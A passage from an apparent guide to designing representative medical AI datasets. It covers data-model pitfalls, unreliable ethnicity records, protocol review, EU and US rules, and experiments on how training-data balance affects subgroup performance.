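Field names in the OMOP data model can mislead. Vanderbilt's *OMOP Common Data Model Documentation* defines the "gender" field as biological sex at birth. The "ethnicity" field has only two values, Hispanic or not, and a field guide from InterHop reserves it for American data. UCLH, a London hospital trust, therefore puts British ethnicity categories in the "race" field and leaves "ethnicity" unused. A researcher who combined UCLH and American records using the "ethnicity" field would find no ethnicity data for the UCLH patients.

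OMOP also loses detail that the schema above would keep. HL7's *FHIR to OMOP FHIR IG*, a guide to converting records, lists race and ethnicity as compulsory, so a patient who declined to answer and a patient whom nobody asked may both end up with the code for "no match". Emory University warns its researchers that the Person table holds only a patient's current details. The table's "care site" is where the patient's doctor usually works, which may not be where the X-ray was taken. A team can avoid most of these problems by keeping its own table of original answers, with dates, and filling in the OMOP fields from it.

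DICOM's *Information Object Definitions* (2025) replaces the "Ethnic Group" field with one that can hold several values. Software that looks only for the old field may miss ethnicity data in newer files, so the team should check which fields its scanners write and its programs read.

### Categories that leave people out

In the Spanish hearing study, a small pilot with a free-text option would almost certainly have exposed the missing category for homemakers. Since 35% of the women belonged in it, a pilot of ten women would have had about a 1% chance (0.65¹⁰) of including none.

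The data did not include gender, which would have been simpler to ask about than to infer. Arias-Duart and colleagues note that they could have derived a gender score from other variables, but such a score depends on someone's judgement of which traits count as masculine or feminine.

Broad categories can also hide a problem. In the project's Alzheimer's study, the women were on average two years younger than the men among both healthy participants and patients with Alzheimer's, and four years younger among people with mild cognitive impairment. A model could mistake that age difference for an effect of the disease. The researchers could see the difference because they had each person's age and sex. Ten-year age bands might have hidden it.

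### How unreliable ethnicity fields are

Hospital records often contain an ethnicity that the patient would not have chosen. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen, 2025) collects the American evidence. At two New York clinics, 33% and 22% of surveyed patients described themselves differently from how the clinic's database did. In a New York health system with 2.5 million patients, 57.9% had no race or ethnicity on record. Among patients there who entered their own, 66.5% chose different categories from those in their record, although some of those records may have been blank.

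The errors affect some groups more than others. When researchers compared records for the same patients at two different hospitals, White and Black patients usually had the same category in both, but agreement was very low for everyone else. Clerks sometimes guess from a patient's surname or appearance, partly because they find the question awkward. In one survey, 28% of patients were also uncomfortable giving this information to a clerk.

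Wrong entries make a performance gap look smaller. Suppose a model detects 90% of 800 ill patients in group A and 70% of 200 in group B, but staff have recorded 50 patients from each group as members of the other. The patients recorded as group B are then 150 from B and 50 from A, and the model detects 75% of them. It detects 89% of those recorded as group A. The measured gap is 14 points, although the true gap is 20. A quarter of group B has the wrong entry, which is about the error rate at the two clinics.

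Hospitals also use different categories. Tsalidis and colleagues describe CHoRUS, an American project assembling the records of more than 100,000 critically ill patients. Every site used the two standard options for ethnicity, but some had over 100 subcategories. Some sites offered "multiracial" as a single option, and others let patients tick all that applied. Letting patients tick all that apply is safer, because a team can later combine several ticks into "multiracial" but can't recover the individual categories from "multiracial".

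For a new collection, Tsalidis and colleagues recommend asking patients themselves, explaining why, training staff, and using detailed local categories. Those categories need to fit into the national ones, and the team should keep the detailed answers because national categories change, as they did in the US in March 2024.

A team reusing hospital records can first check the recorded race and ethnicity against what patients or their families report. Cowden, Drake and colleagues (2025) did this in *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record*, surveying patients and their families in four settings, from the emergency room to primary care, and comparing the answers with the children's records. If 25% of entries are wrong, a survey of 200 patients will estimate that rate to within about 6 points. The team should also check the error rate in each group, since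 the overall rate mostly reflects the largest group.

### Inferring a missing characteristic

If a dataset doesn't record ethnicity, researchers sometimes infer it. The best-known American method combines a person's surname with census data on the ethnic make-up of their neighbourhood. Wang and Singh (2025), in *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty*, tested whether such guesses are good enough for correcting a model's bias. They supplied six correction methods with sex or race inferred at different levels of accuracy. Some of these methods change the training data, some change the training itself, and some change the finished model's outputs.

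With reasonably accurate guesses, the corrected models were fairer than the best uncorrected one, and their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was similar. The correction least affected by wrong guesses alters the model's inputs until they have the same distribution in every group. But the study used no medical data and reduced sex and race to two values each, so it offers a clinical team only limited reassurance.

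Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to how much harm the guesses do. Wang and Singh cite earlier work in which several methods inferred the characteristic with 82% to 85% accuracy but distorted the fairness measurements differently because they were wrong about different people. They also cite a finding that the surname method tends to make models look fairer than they are, as the clerks' errors did in the example above. Inference is therefore a fallback for existing records. If a team uses it, the "source" field should mark the inferred values so that others can repeat the analysis without them.

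### Subgroups that nobody named

In the chest X-ray study by Bissoto and colleagues, the algorithm that searched for poorly served patients sorted the images into 15 groups using their visual features and the model's predictions. Sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across these groups, compared with 0.39 to 0.60 across groups defined by metadata.

Part of that difference comes from the method. In the group with the lowest accuracy, 0.61, the model had flagged almost everyone, healthy or not. An algorithm that sorts images partly by the model's predictions will tend to produce such a group. Without that group, accuracy ranges from 0.76 to 0.92 across the discovered groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across the metadata groups, so the gap is only slightly larger. The lowest AUC is still worse for the discovered groups, at 0.77 compared with 0.82 for the metadata groups.

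For planning, the more useful result is that technical features, above all the X-ray view, best explained the discovered groups. Front-to-back X-rays magnify the heart, and the model detected 46% of enlarged hearts in that view, compared with 59% in the back-to-front view. Sex had a mild influence on a third of the groups, and ethnicity had hardly any.

Pacemakers characterised one of the groups on which the model performed worst, although only 200 test images were annotated for them. Training the model to do better on that group raised its balanced accuracy on the pacemaker images from 70.0% to 73.2%, a small gain on few images. The metadata did not explain some other groups. Two had similar metadata, both with tubes or other support devices, but the model detected 39% of cases in one and 15% in the other, so the images must differ in some way that was not recorded.

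Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, found a similar pattern in photographs of skin lesions. They used an algorithm to group similar images, and the AUC ranged from 0.61 to 0.82 across the groups, which matched age and sex poorly. The test set had only about 1,000 images, so some of that range is probably due to chance. In three datasets, the researchers then trained models to perform evenly across groups like these, without using demographic information. For five of the six training methods, the AUC gap between demographic groups was smaller on average than when they trained on the demographic groups directly.

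Demographic fields are still necessary, because the researchers needed each patient's age, sex or skin type to tell whether the gap had narrowed. Technical fields deserve as much care. A team should keep the full image header, have the radiographer note pacemakers and tubes, and store the original images so that someone can annotate them later if an unexplained group turns up.

### The STANDING Together recommendations

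The fullest published guide to documenting a health dataset comes from STANDING Together, an international project led from Birmingham, England. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer et al., 2024) sets out the project's 29 recommendations, 18 for people who create and document datasets and 11 for people who use them.

The project drafted its list from a systematic review and a survey, then put it to three rounds of online voting, with 194, 106 and 71 participants. An item would be dropped only if at least 75% voted to exclude it, and none were. At a two-day meeting in June 2023, where an item needed 70% of the votes to stay, 26 people removed three items and added one. Many of the online voters had volunteered through the project's website or social media, so they probably already favoured better documentation. The recommendations therefore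 reflect what informed people consider good practice, but nobody has tested whether following them narrows performance gaps. The British and Australian regulators of medical devices have included them in guidance, according to the University of Birmingham's *New Recommendations to Increase Transparency and Tackle Potential Bias in Medical AI*.

Most of the 18 items describe what to disclose about a finished dataset, but a team can disclose only what it has kept. Translated into tasks during collection, the main ones are:

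| What to disclose | What to keep while collecting |
|---|---|
| Groups in the data, and groups known to be missing | Each person's characteristics; whom the sites and eligibility rules left out |
| How the team obtained those characteristics | The source, the original answer and any later regrouping |
| Shares of "unknown", "other" and "prefer not to say" | A separate code for each |
| Missing data, and differences between groups | The reason for each missing value |
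| Measurements that are less certain for some groups | The device, sensor and software behind each variable |
| Labels at high risk of bias | Who labelled what, and which labels are proxies |
| Changes over time | Dates of new equipment, tests and guidelines |
| The part patients played | The log of requests from the consultation |

Alderman and colleagues want patients to report their own characteristics wherever possible. They accept that a team may not manage every item on their list, and ask teams to explain any omission. They intend the list to prompt thought, and they warn against using it as a checklist.

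These disclosures usually go in a datasheet, a document that answers standard questions about a dataset's purpose, contents and collection process. Healthsheet is a version for medical data. Teams tend to write datasheets at the end, but drafting one before enrolment is more useful because a question the team can't answer points to a missing field.

### Protecting the people in the data

Fields that reveal a performance gap can also reveal who someone is. Age, sex, ethnicity and place are quasi-identifiers, which may identify someone in combination but not alone. Suppose a team releases data on 4,000 people aged 40 to 89, with their age in years, sex, one of four ethnic groups, one of three sites and one of four stages of disease. That allows 50 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 4,800 combinations. If people fell into them at random, about 1,740 would have a combination nobody else had. A neighbour who knew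 one of them had taken part could find their record. With ten-year age bands there are 480 combinations, and only about one person would be unique. Real populations are less even, so more people would stand out in both cases.

Small cells in published tables carry the same risk. Hiding a cell of three people doesn't help if the table also gives the total and the other cells, because a reader can find the hidden number by subtraction. The team then has to hide a second cell or merge categories.

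The law restricts several fields in the schema. *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI* (Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues, 2025) lists the 18 kinds of identifier that American hospitals must remove under the simplest legal route to sharing data. These include device serial numbers, exact dates, and most areas smaller than a state. A team can often keep the useful information by storing the scanner's model instead of its serial number, days since the first visit instead of the date, and the type of hospital instead of its name. Alternatively, an expert can certify that the risk of identifying anyone is minimal.

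European law is stricter and still counts data as personal when a code replaces the name, although truly anonymous data are not personal. Codes remain useful because they let a team add later test results to the right record. Mackenzie and colleagues describe a system that replaces the patient's identifier twice, in two places under separate control, so that researchers have neither the original data nor the keys. Whether a team may process ethnicity to check for bias is a separate legal question for the protocol review.

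The public release of AI-READI, the American diabetes project, leaves out sex, ethnicity, medications and postcode, and users may study only type 2 diabetes. Hallaj and colleagues explain that the team withheld sex and ethnicity to prevent findings that might stigmatise some groups. But someone who trains a model on the public data can't check whether it works worse for women or for Black patients. Researchers who sign an agreement can use a second release that contains every field. The project's datasheet gives the total for each group, which Alderman and colleagues recommend when individual values would put people at risk, but readers can't use these totals to check how a model performs for each group. The team could run outside models itself and release only the results for each subgroup, as with data that a community controls.

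Data can still identify people after sensitive fields are removed. In studies that Hallaj and colleagues reviewed, software recognised individuals from their retinal images with 95% to 99% accuracy. Linking such an image to a name still requires another source, such as a leaked hospital file. AI-READI therefore also requires users of its public data to log in with a verified identity, promise not to identify anyone, and let the project publish their names and purposes. It marks each downloaded file so it can trace leaks.

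Participants can leave AI-READI at any time, but data the project has already shared may stay in circulation. A team therefore has to decide which fields will be public, and tell participants, before anyone signs a consent form.

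## Reviewing the protocol before collection starts

An ethics committee must approve the consent form, usually along with the whole protocol, before staff can enrol anyone. The committee's main job is to protect participants, so it can approve a study whose data will produce a model that works poorly for other people. Many teams still treat this approval as the review of their plan.

### Who can review a plan

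| Reviewer | Well placed to notice | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics committee | Risky or tiring visits, unclear consent, weak privacy | Whether the sample suits the model |
| Statistician | Too few cases in a subgroup, controls who differ from patients | Diagnoses that doctors miss more often in one group |
| Clinician from a place where the model will run | Controls who would never visit that clinic, different equipment | Faults in the numbers |
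| Patient reviewer | Visits people can't manage, answer options that leave them out | Faults in the analysis |
| Funder | A budget without follow-up, interpreters or travel | Details settled after the grant application |
| Regulator | Data that don't match the product's stated use | Research that never leads to a product |

The clinician reviewing the protocol should come from outside the team's own hospital, because colleagues who trained together share diagnostic habits. Regulators often don't see the data until a company applies to sell its product. In the United States, a company can ask the FDA to comment on a study plan earlier, ideally before the first patient enrols.

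### What ethics committees lack

*Specific challenges posed by artificial intelligence in research ethics* (Bouhouita-Guermech, Gogognon and Bélisle-Pipon, 2023) reviews 28 papers published between 2016 and 2021. It concludes that ethics committees lack the knowledge, tools and agreed standards to assess AI research, and have no effective method for judging whether an AI system's results are valid. Committees also concentrate on what happens to participants during or soon after a study, and pay less attention to the effects of others later using the results, such as the finished model misdiagnosing a patient in another city.

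The evidence is limited because the search included commentaries and editorials, so the conclusion partly reflects opinion. Committees may also have learned a good deal since 2021, but Nichol and colleagues found in 2026 that existing guidance still gave little direction on how to review trials of AI that works without a specialist's oversight.

Some projects never go before an ethics committee. Bouhouita-Guermech and colleagues note that in the United Kingdom, research on anonymous health records held under a data agreement may not need ethics approval. A team reusing old records may therefore have to find its own reviewers.

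Ethics rules can also affect who ends up in the sample. Some researchers argue that asking permission for every record in a large dataset makes the data less representative, because some groups agree more often than others. A committee may have good reasons to require individual consent, but the statistician should then estimate who will be missing.

### Questions to ask, in order

The questions below are ordered so that later decisions depend on earlier ones. A reviewer who doesn't get an adequate answer to one should usually send the protocol back before going on to the next.

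| Question | An adequate answer contains |
|---|---|
| 1. Whom will the model score, and who will act on the score? | A place, a stage of care and a rough yearly number of patients |
| 2. How good must it be, and for whom? | A named measure, a list of subgroups and a minimum for each |
| 3. Does the recorded outcome capture what the team cares about? | The steps a patient goes through before the outcome appears in the record, and a direct check on a sample |
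| 4. Who assigns the labels, and with which instruments? | At least two labellers, agreement by subgroup, and who took part in each device's calibration |
| 5. Whom do the sites and eligibility rules leave out? | A count of the target population after each rule, by subgroup |
| 6. Could someone tell patients from controls without the clinical data? | The source of the controls, and the AUC expected from age, sex and site alone |
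| 7. How many people with the condition will each subgroup supply? | Separate numbers for training and testing, with an allowance for dropout |
| 8. How will staff find them? | Eligible patients counted in the records, a budget and dates for checking progress |
| 9. Which characteristics will staff record, and who may see them? | The list of fields, the legal basis for each sensitive one and matching words in the consent form |
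| 10. What did patients and clinicians change? | The log of requests and decisions |
| 11. What happens if a subgroup falls short? | A named person who will decide whether to extend recruitment or narrow the model's stated use |

A useful answer is specific enough that someone could later show it was wrong. For example, "enroll 196 women with the condition at three hospitals by March 2028" is more useful than "recruit a diverse sample", because anyone can check whether the team did it.

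### A flawed protocol

Suppose a company wants to train a model that detects heart failure from a wristband recording of the heart's electrical activity, and to sell it to family doctors across the country. It will enrol 300 patients at one private heart hospital and 300 healthy volunteers from the hospital's staff and patients' relatives. The patients are 70 years old on average and the volunteers 56, with a standard deviation of 10 years in both groups. Everyone wears the same make of wristband. The form records age and sex but not ethnicity, and the company justifies the total of 600 in the protocol by citing earlier studies of that size.

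An ethics committee would probably approve this protocol, because the wristband is harmless, the consent form is clear and the company will store the data under codes. But the questions above immediately show that it sets no minimum performance for any subgroup. For question 6, the earlier calculation for age gaps gives an AUC of 0.84 from age alone.

| Fault | Mending it before collection | Mending it afterwards |
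|---|---|---|
| One private hospital | Add public and rural clinics that each supply patients and controls | Only by collecting new data, or by limiting the model to similar hospitals |
| Younger controls | Recruit people whom a doctor suspected of heart failure but who didn't have it | In part, by restricting or reweighting ages |
| One device | Use a second make for some patients and some controls at every site | In part, by testing a new group of people on both makes |
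| No ethnicity field | Add a question | In part, by phoning participants or using hospital records, which are often wrong |
| No numbers per group | Set targets, and find the money for them | Only by enrolling more people |

The repairs in the last column are weaker than they look. About 8% of the volunteers, or 24 people, would be over 70. Reweighting can give those 24 more weight, but the margin of error on a specificity of 85% would still be about 14 points. If 5% of the patients belong to an ethnic minority, the company has 15 cases for measuring sensitivity in that group, and the margin is about 18 points. Phoning everyone to ask about ethnicity would reveal that shortage but would not add any cases.

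The company could avoid collecting new data by selling the model only to private heart hospitals that use the same wristband. That would be honest, but these hospitals have specialists and better tests, so they don't much need the model.

### Registering the plan

Registering a protocol means putting a dated copy in a public registry, such as ClinicalTrials.gov or the Open Science Framework, before collection starts. The list of subgroup comparisons matters most for fairness. Without a registered list, a team that compares many subgroups can present a chance finding as a real gap, or leave out the measures that show a real gap.

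A protocol entry for a subgroup comparison might read: "We will compare sensitivity between women and men at a cut-off of 30% risk, using only patients from the reserved hospital. We expect at least 196 cases of each sex, and will call the model acceptable if the lower end of each confidence interval is above 75%." The team can still explore other subgroups if it labels those results exploratory. If it uses an algorithm to find subgroups, it can't name them in advance, but it can register the algorithm and the data to be searched.

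Plans can change for good reasons, and a registry keeps the old version beside the new one. When AI-READI, the American diabetes project, dropped its target for ethnic groups, outsiders had to compare documents to find out. A dated amendment with a sentence of explanation would have made the change clear. Registration doesn't improve a bad plan, though, and registries don't usually check whether a design is good.

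### What the published guidelines cover

Three guidelines come up often, and each serves a different moment:

- TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a 27-item checklist for papers about prediction models. Authors report where and when they collected the data, who was eligible, how they arrived at the sample size and how they handled missing values. They also report whether they assessed the outcome in the same way across social groups, and whether a protocol and registration exist.
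- PROBAST+AI (2025) is a tool for judging such models. Assessors look for likely bias in four areas: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. Its 2019 predecessor already counted against a study that recruited cases and controls separately, as the heart failure protocol does.
- SPIRIT-AI (2020) is for protocols of trials that test a finished AI system on patients. Its authors want eligibility rules for the input data as well as for the people, and a plan for poor or missing inputs. A rule that drops blurred scans, for example, will exclude more people who can't lie still.

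Only SPIRIT-AI is meant for protocols, but a planning team can also use TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI before enrolling anyone. The team can draft the methods section of its future paper from the TRIPOD+AI checklist, where any blank shows a decision it hasn't made, and then ask a colleague to assess the draft with PROBAST+AI.

The broadest international agreement on the design stage is *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025), the work of 117 experts from 50 countries. They reached 30 recommendations over two years and eight rounds of comment, with less than 5% disagreement in the final vote. Ten belong to the design phase:

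1. Involve people from different disciplines, including patients.
2. Define the intended use and what users need.
3. Define the clinical settings and how they differ.
4. List the sources of variation in the data, such as equipment and operators.
5. List the possible sources of bias, including ones specific to the disease, such as skin colour in skin cancer.
6. Decide whether users need explanations of the model's output.
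7. Investigate ethical issues specific to the application.
8. Investigate social and environmental effects.
9. Use shared standards for definitions, labels and data formats.
10. Set up a process for managing risks.

These ten cover the first questions in the review well but the numerical ones poorly. None covers how many patients each subgroup needs. Choosing the performance measures comes two phases later, under evaluation, after the team has fixed its sample.

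Lekadir and colleagues also put surprisingly little emphasis on recording patients' characteristics. For tools heading for the clinic, the experts graded checking for bias "highly recommended", but collecting the attributes needed for that check only "recommended", the lower of the two grades. Privacy may be part of the reason, since they want consent and ethics approval for these fields to balance the benefits against the risk of identifying someone. For incomplete records, they suggest filling in the missing attributes or removing the samples. Removal is risky because the groups with the most missing entries would shrink most.

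The experts rejected a proposal to require outside parties to run clinical evaluations because they considered it impractical at scale, especially where resources are limited. Most patient advocates joined only in the sixth round. Like the STANDING Together recommendations on documenting datasets, the list is informed opinion, and its developers did not test whether teams that follow it build fairer models.

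### European law in December 2026

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets detailed legal rules on training data. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that sells it, must manage its data properly from the start, including the design choices, how it collected the data, where the data came from and, for personal data, why someone first collected them. The provider must also look for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps against them. Its datasets must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system is for.

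These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026:

| Kind of high-risk system | Article 10 applies from |
|---|---|
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Uses that the Act lists separately, such as triage of emergency patients | 2 December 2027 |

The Act classes a medical device as high-risk only if an outside body has to certify it, so Lekadir and colleagues are wrong to write that it classes all AI tools in healthcare that way. The Act also exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A university that only publishes a paper therefore has no duties under Article 10. If a company later builds a product on the university's data, it has to account for their origin and will need the documents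 the university kept.

The delay helps data teams less than it seems to, because a two-year collection that starts in 2027 will supply a product that reaches the market after August 2028. Companies will also have to prepare without much technical help. Most of the standards meant to show them how to comply were unfinished in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its author keeps up to date.

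Since ethnicity and health are sensitive data under European privacy law, a company needs a legal basis to use them in checking for bias. The 2026 amendment moved that permission from Article 10 to a new Article 4a and extended it to AI that isn't high-risk. Article 4a already applies, so companies can check for bias before the duty to do so begins. The conditions are strict:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not do the job.
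- The company limits reuse, controls access and uses safeguards such as replacing names with codes.
- It does not pass the data to anyone else.
- It deletes them once it has corrected the bias, or when the storage period ends if that comes first.
- It records why it needed them.

Article 4a bans passing the data on, so it is a poor basis for a dataset that others will use. It suits a company checking records it already holds. A team that is about to meet its participants can instead ask for their explicit consent and name the bias checks and later sharing in the consent form. In January 2026, European data protection authorities recommended that processing under Article 4a stay strictly necessary and clearly bounded, according to National Law Review (2026).

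The rules for medical devices may change again. For now, the Act's requirements still apply directly to medical devices, as Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify devices, pointed out in 2026. But the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing (2026). The European Parliament planned to vote on the revision in December 2026, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported. After a vote, the Parliament would still have to agree a text with the member states. Article 10 is still the sensible target for a team planning now, since no plausible version of device law would accept an undocumented, unrepresentative dataset.

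### American rules

The United States has no equivalent of Article 10. The FDA and its partners in other countries published principles of good machine learning practice in 2021. Abràmoff and colleagues, some of whom worked at the FDA, cite these principles in advising developers to consider whether the training and test data sufficiently represent the intended patients by age, gender, sex, race and ethnicity.

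In January 2025 the FDA issued a fuller draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It recommends that a company applying to sell a device explain how it collected its data, how the people in the data compare with the intended patients, and how performance differs between subgroups. Like the oximeter guidance, the draft is advice. Taylor reported in October 2026 that the agency would prioritise guidance on AI in the coming year, so a team should check for a newer version before finalising its protocol.

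Diversity action plans would go further. Under a law Congress passed in December 2022, sponsors of late-stage drug trials and many device studies must give the FDA enrolment goals by age, sex, race and ethnicity, with their reasons and a plan for meeting them. This applies only to studies that start enrolling at least 180 days after the FDA publishes its final guidance, so sponsors have no enforceable duty to submit a plan until then. The agency published a draft in June 2024, took it off its website in January 2025, restored it after a court order, and then missed the June 2025 deadline for a final version. Even once the requirement takes effect, it would cover studies that test a device for approval, but usually not data collection meant only for training a model. A team can still write such a plan for its own use, since it would contain much the same information as the answers to questions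 7 and 8.

### Whether review changes a protocol

The closest evidence comes from Stanford University, where a large AI grant programme withheld funding until an interdisciplinary panel had reviewed each project's risks to society. *Ethics and society review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) reports that 58% of the researchers surveyed felt the process had influenced their project's design (interval 37% to 77%). Representation in datasets was among the problems the panel raised most often.

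This is weak evidence for medical data. The projects came from many fields, the researchers were judging their own work, and there was no comparison group. A researcher's feeling of being influenced also does not show that a project enrolled different patients. No published study appears to have tested whether models have smaller performance gaps when their data plans go through such a review.

Better evidence would be inexpensive to gather. A team can publish its pre-review protocol beside the final one, so readers can count the changes. A funder could go further by randomly assigning half of its projects to a full review, then comparing how many cases each project ended up with in its smallest subgroup.

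### Delay and box-ticking

Review takes time, but it can save more than it takes. Suppose each visit in the heart failure study takes two hours of staff time. Replacing the 300 unsuitable controls would then take 600 hours. If six reviewers spend four hours each and the team spends 16 hours answering them, the review takes 40 hours. It saves time on average if it has at least a 7% chance of preventing that one mistake. But if two coordinators sit idle for four weeks while they wait, the total rises to 360 hours and the required chance rises to 60%. The review is therefore best done before hiring, alongside work that has to happen anyway, such as arranging contracts with laboratories. The team can also send reviewers a two-page summary first and the full protocol later.

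Lost time is harder to make up when several hospitals each need their own approval. A team can then start at the sites that are ready, as long as it reserves places for the others and waits for them to join before building the model.

The other objection is that review turns into paperwork. Raposo (2026) makes a legal version of this objection in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment only postponed the problem. Long lists do encourage stock answers, and a small hospital may spend its few free hours on forms that a large company would give to a specialist.

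Shorter lists help, and so does asking for numbers that reviewers can check. A funder or hospital can also test its reviewers occasionally by sending them a protocol with known faults, like the one above, and counting how many they find. If they approve it, their form isn't preventing flawed data collection.

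## Does changing who is in the training data narrow performance gaps?

In experiments, increasing a group's share of the training data improved model performance a lot for some groups and not at all for others. Researchers drew many training sets from one existing dataset, each with a different mix of patients, and compared the resulting models. Reviewers who find a small subgroup in a protocol usually ask the team to enrol more people from it, but this may not improve the model's performance for that group.

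### Women and men in chest X-rays

Much of the case for balanced medical imaging datasets goes back to Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 diseases extracted by software from radiologists' reports. They trained one model on X-rays of men and another on X-rays of women, with the same number of images of each disease, and tested both models on each sex separately, repeating this 20 times with different random selections. Models did consistently worse on the sex they had not been trained on. The result held for a second collection of 224,316 X-rays and for two other network designs.

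The researchers then varied the share of women in the training data in steps of 25 percentage points. When one sex supplied only a quarter of the images, the average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced set. But models trained on a balanced set performed as well on women as models trained only on women, and the same was true for men. Larrazabal and colleagues concluded that designers of medical datasets should prioritize diversity, and urged regulators to explicitly recommend gender balance.

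Their result also shows that replacing X-rays of men with X-rays of women eventually stops improving the model's performance on women. The total number of images was fixed, so the balanced set contained half as many X-rays of women as the women-only set, yet the model trained on it performed no measurably worse on women.

The article shows the size of these drops only in graphs. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for the same collection, using sensitivity instead of AUC. With the original data, in which 46% of the images came from women, the model's sensitivity was 1 percentage point lower for women than for men. Removing every woman from the training data widened the gap to 6 points. Removing 80% of them gave a gap of 3 points, which chance could explain. The effect Larrazabal and colleagues found is therefore real, but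 even removing every woman made a fairly small difference to how many ill women the model missed.

### Groups that gain nothing from a larger share

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, compared many more ways of dividing the data into groups. They trained models to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, malignant lesions in skin images, and toxic comments in online text. They first trained each model on a random sample of the data, then fine-tuned it by continuing the training on new data. For each pair of groups, they made 11 fine-tuning sets of the same size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points.

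They summarised each result as a slope, the change in a group's balanced accuracy as its share of the training data rises from 0 to 100%. The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14 (14 percentage points). The table gives some of them in percentage points, averaged over the two groups in each pair. The researchers adjusted either the whole network or only its last layer, which turns the model's internal description of an image into a diagnosis.

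| Images | Groups compared | Whole network adjusted | Last layer adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Side or front view | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Chest X-rays | Portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Under or over 60 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Chest X-rays | Women or men | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chest X-rays | White or not | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Skin images | Collection the image came from | 12.9 | 2.0 |
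| Skin images | Lesion on the trunk or a limb | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| Skin images | Women or men | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Skin images | Under or over 50 | 4.9 | −1.1 |
| Skin images | Two random halves | −1.0 | −0.1 |

The random halves should show no effect, so a slope of about 1 point in the skin images means little. A slope also describes a change from 0% to 100%, which no real team would make. Raising women's share from 30% to 50% is a fifth of that change, and would improve results for women by about 1.2 points in the skin images and less than 0.1 in the chest X-rays. When Alloula and colleagues looked only at shares below 10% or above 90%, the model's error changed about twice as steeply as over the whole range, so the first patients added from a missing group help more than later ones.

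Giving extra places in the training data to the group with the least data or the worst results did not work consistently. A group's share of the earlier training data had no significant relation to its gain in any of the three datasets. Its starting accuracy was related to its gain in the X-rays and the comments but not in the skin images.

### Why some groups gain: latent separation

Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share of the training data matters when the model represents that group's patients differently from other patients. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, called its latent representation, which it uses to produce its answer. If ill women and ill men get similar lists, training on an X-ray of a man improves the model's performance on women nearly as much as training on an X-ray of a woman. If the lists differ, the model needs examples of both.

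They illustrate this with handwritten digits coloured red or green, which the model had to classify as odd or even. Colour is irrelevant to the answer, and a model fine-tuned without any green digits did equally well on green ones. But a model has to recognise a 7 to know that it is odd, and accuracy on high digits fell sharply when the fine-tuning data contained only low ones. The groups had the same size, share of odd digits and starting accuracy, so these could not explain the difference.

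The researchers measured separation with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between two groups in the probability of any set of representations. It runs from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). They calculated it separately for people with and without the condition, because a difference in disease rates alone would otherwise make the groups look different.

They also proved a guarantee for models in which only the last layer changes. Suppose two such models learn from different mixes of patients, and the distance between the groups is at most ε. Then for any group g:

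$$\left|\text{accuracy}^{(1)}_g - \text{accuracy}^{(2)}_g\right| \le 2\varepsilon + \left|\text{accuracy}^{(1)} - \text{accuracy}^{(2)}\right|$$

The terms without g are the two models' accuracies for everyone. The last layer's only input is the representation, so if ill patients in both groups have nearly the same representations, a model that detects 80% of all ill patients must detect 80% of those in each group, to within ε. This holds for both models, so their errors add up to at most 2ε. If the distance ε is 0.02 and the models' overall accuracies differ by half a point, changing the training mix can't move any group's accuracy by more than 4.5 points.

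The guarantee is loose in practice. The distance was 0.17 between low and high digits and about half that between red and green digits. For colour, the theorem therefore allows a change of about 17 points, but the actual change was close to zero. Random groupings of the same images gave a distance almost as large as colour did, because small samples inflate the estimate. A small distance means that the mix can't matter much, but a large one doesn't prove that it will.

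The experiments support the wider idea better than the theorem does. In all three real datasets, groups that were further apart in the model's representations were more sensitive to their share of the training data, including when the team fine-tuned the whole network or trained it from scratch. When the researchers forced a model to represent the groups more similarly, the distance fell by about 13% and the slope fell from 0.01 to 0.00. They also tested two radiology models that other teams had pre-trained on more than a million images each. As expected from the distances, balancing the fine-tuning data by X-ray view or scanner type raised accuracy within subgroups by 2 to 3 points, while balancing by sex or ethnicity hardly helped.

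When Bissoto and colleagues looked for poorly served patients, they also found a stronger link to the X-ray view than to sex or ethnicity. A team collecting chest X-rays may therefore benefit more from a good mix of views and scanners in its training data than from exact demographic quotas.

Alloula and colleagues set several limits on this advice. They compared only two groups at a time, so finding no effect when patients were grouped as White or non-White doesn't show that the mix of ethnic groups is irrelevant. They changed each group's share of the training data while keeping the total the same, instead of adding patients. They advise against using the method to set exact ratios and warn that someone could misuse it as an excuse not to collect data from marginalised groups.

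### Missing patients compared with wrong labels

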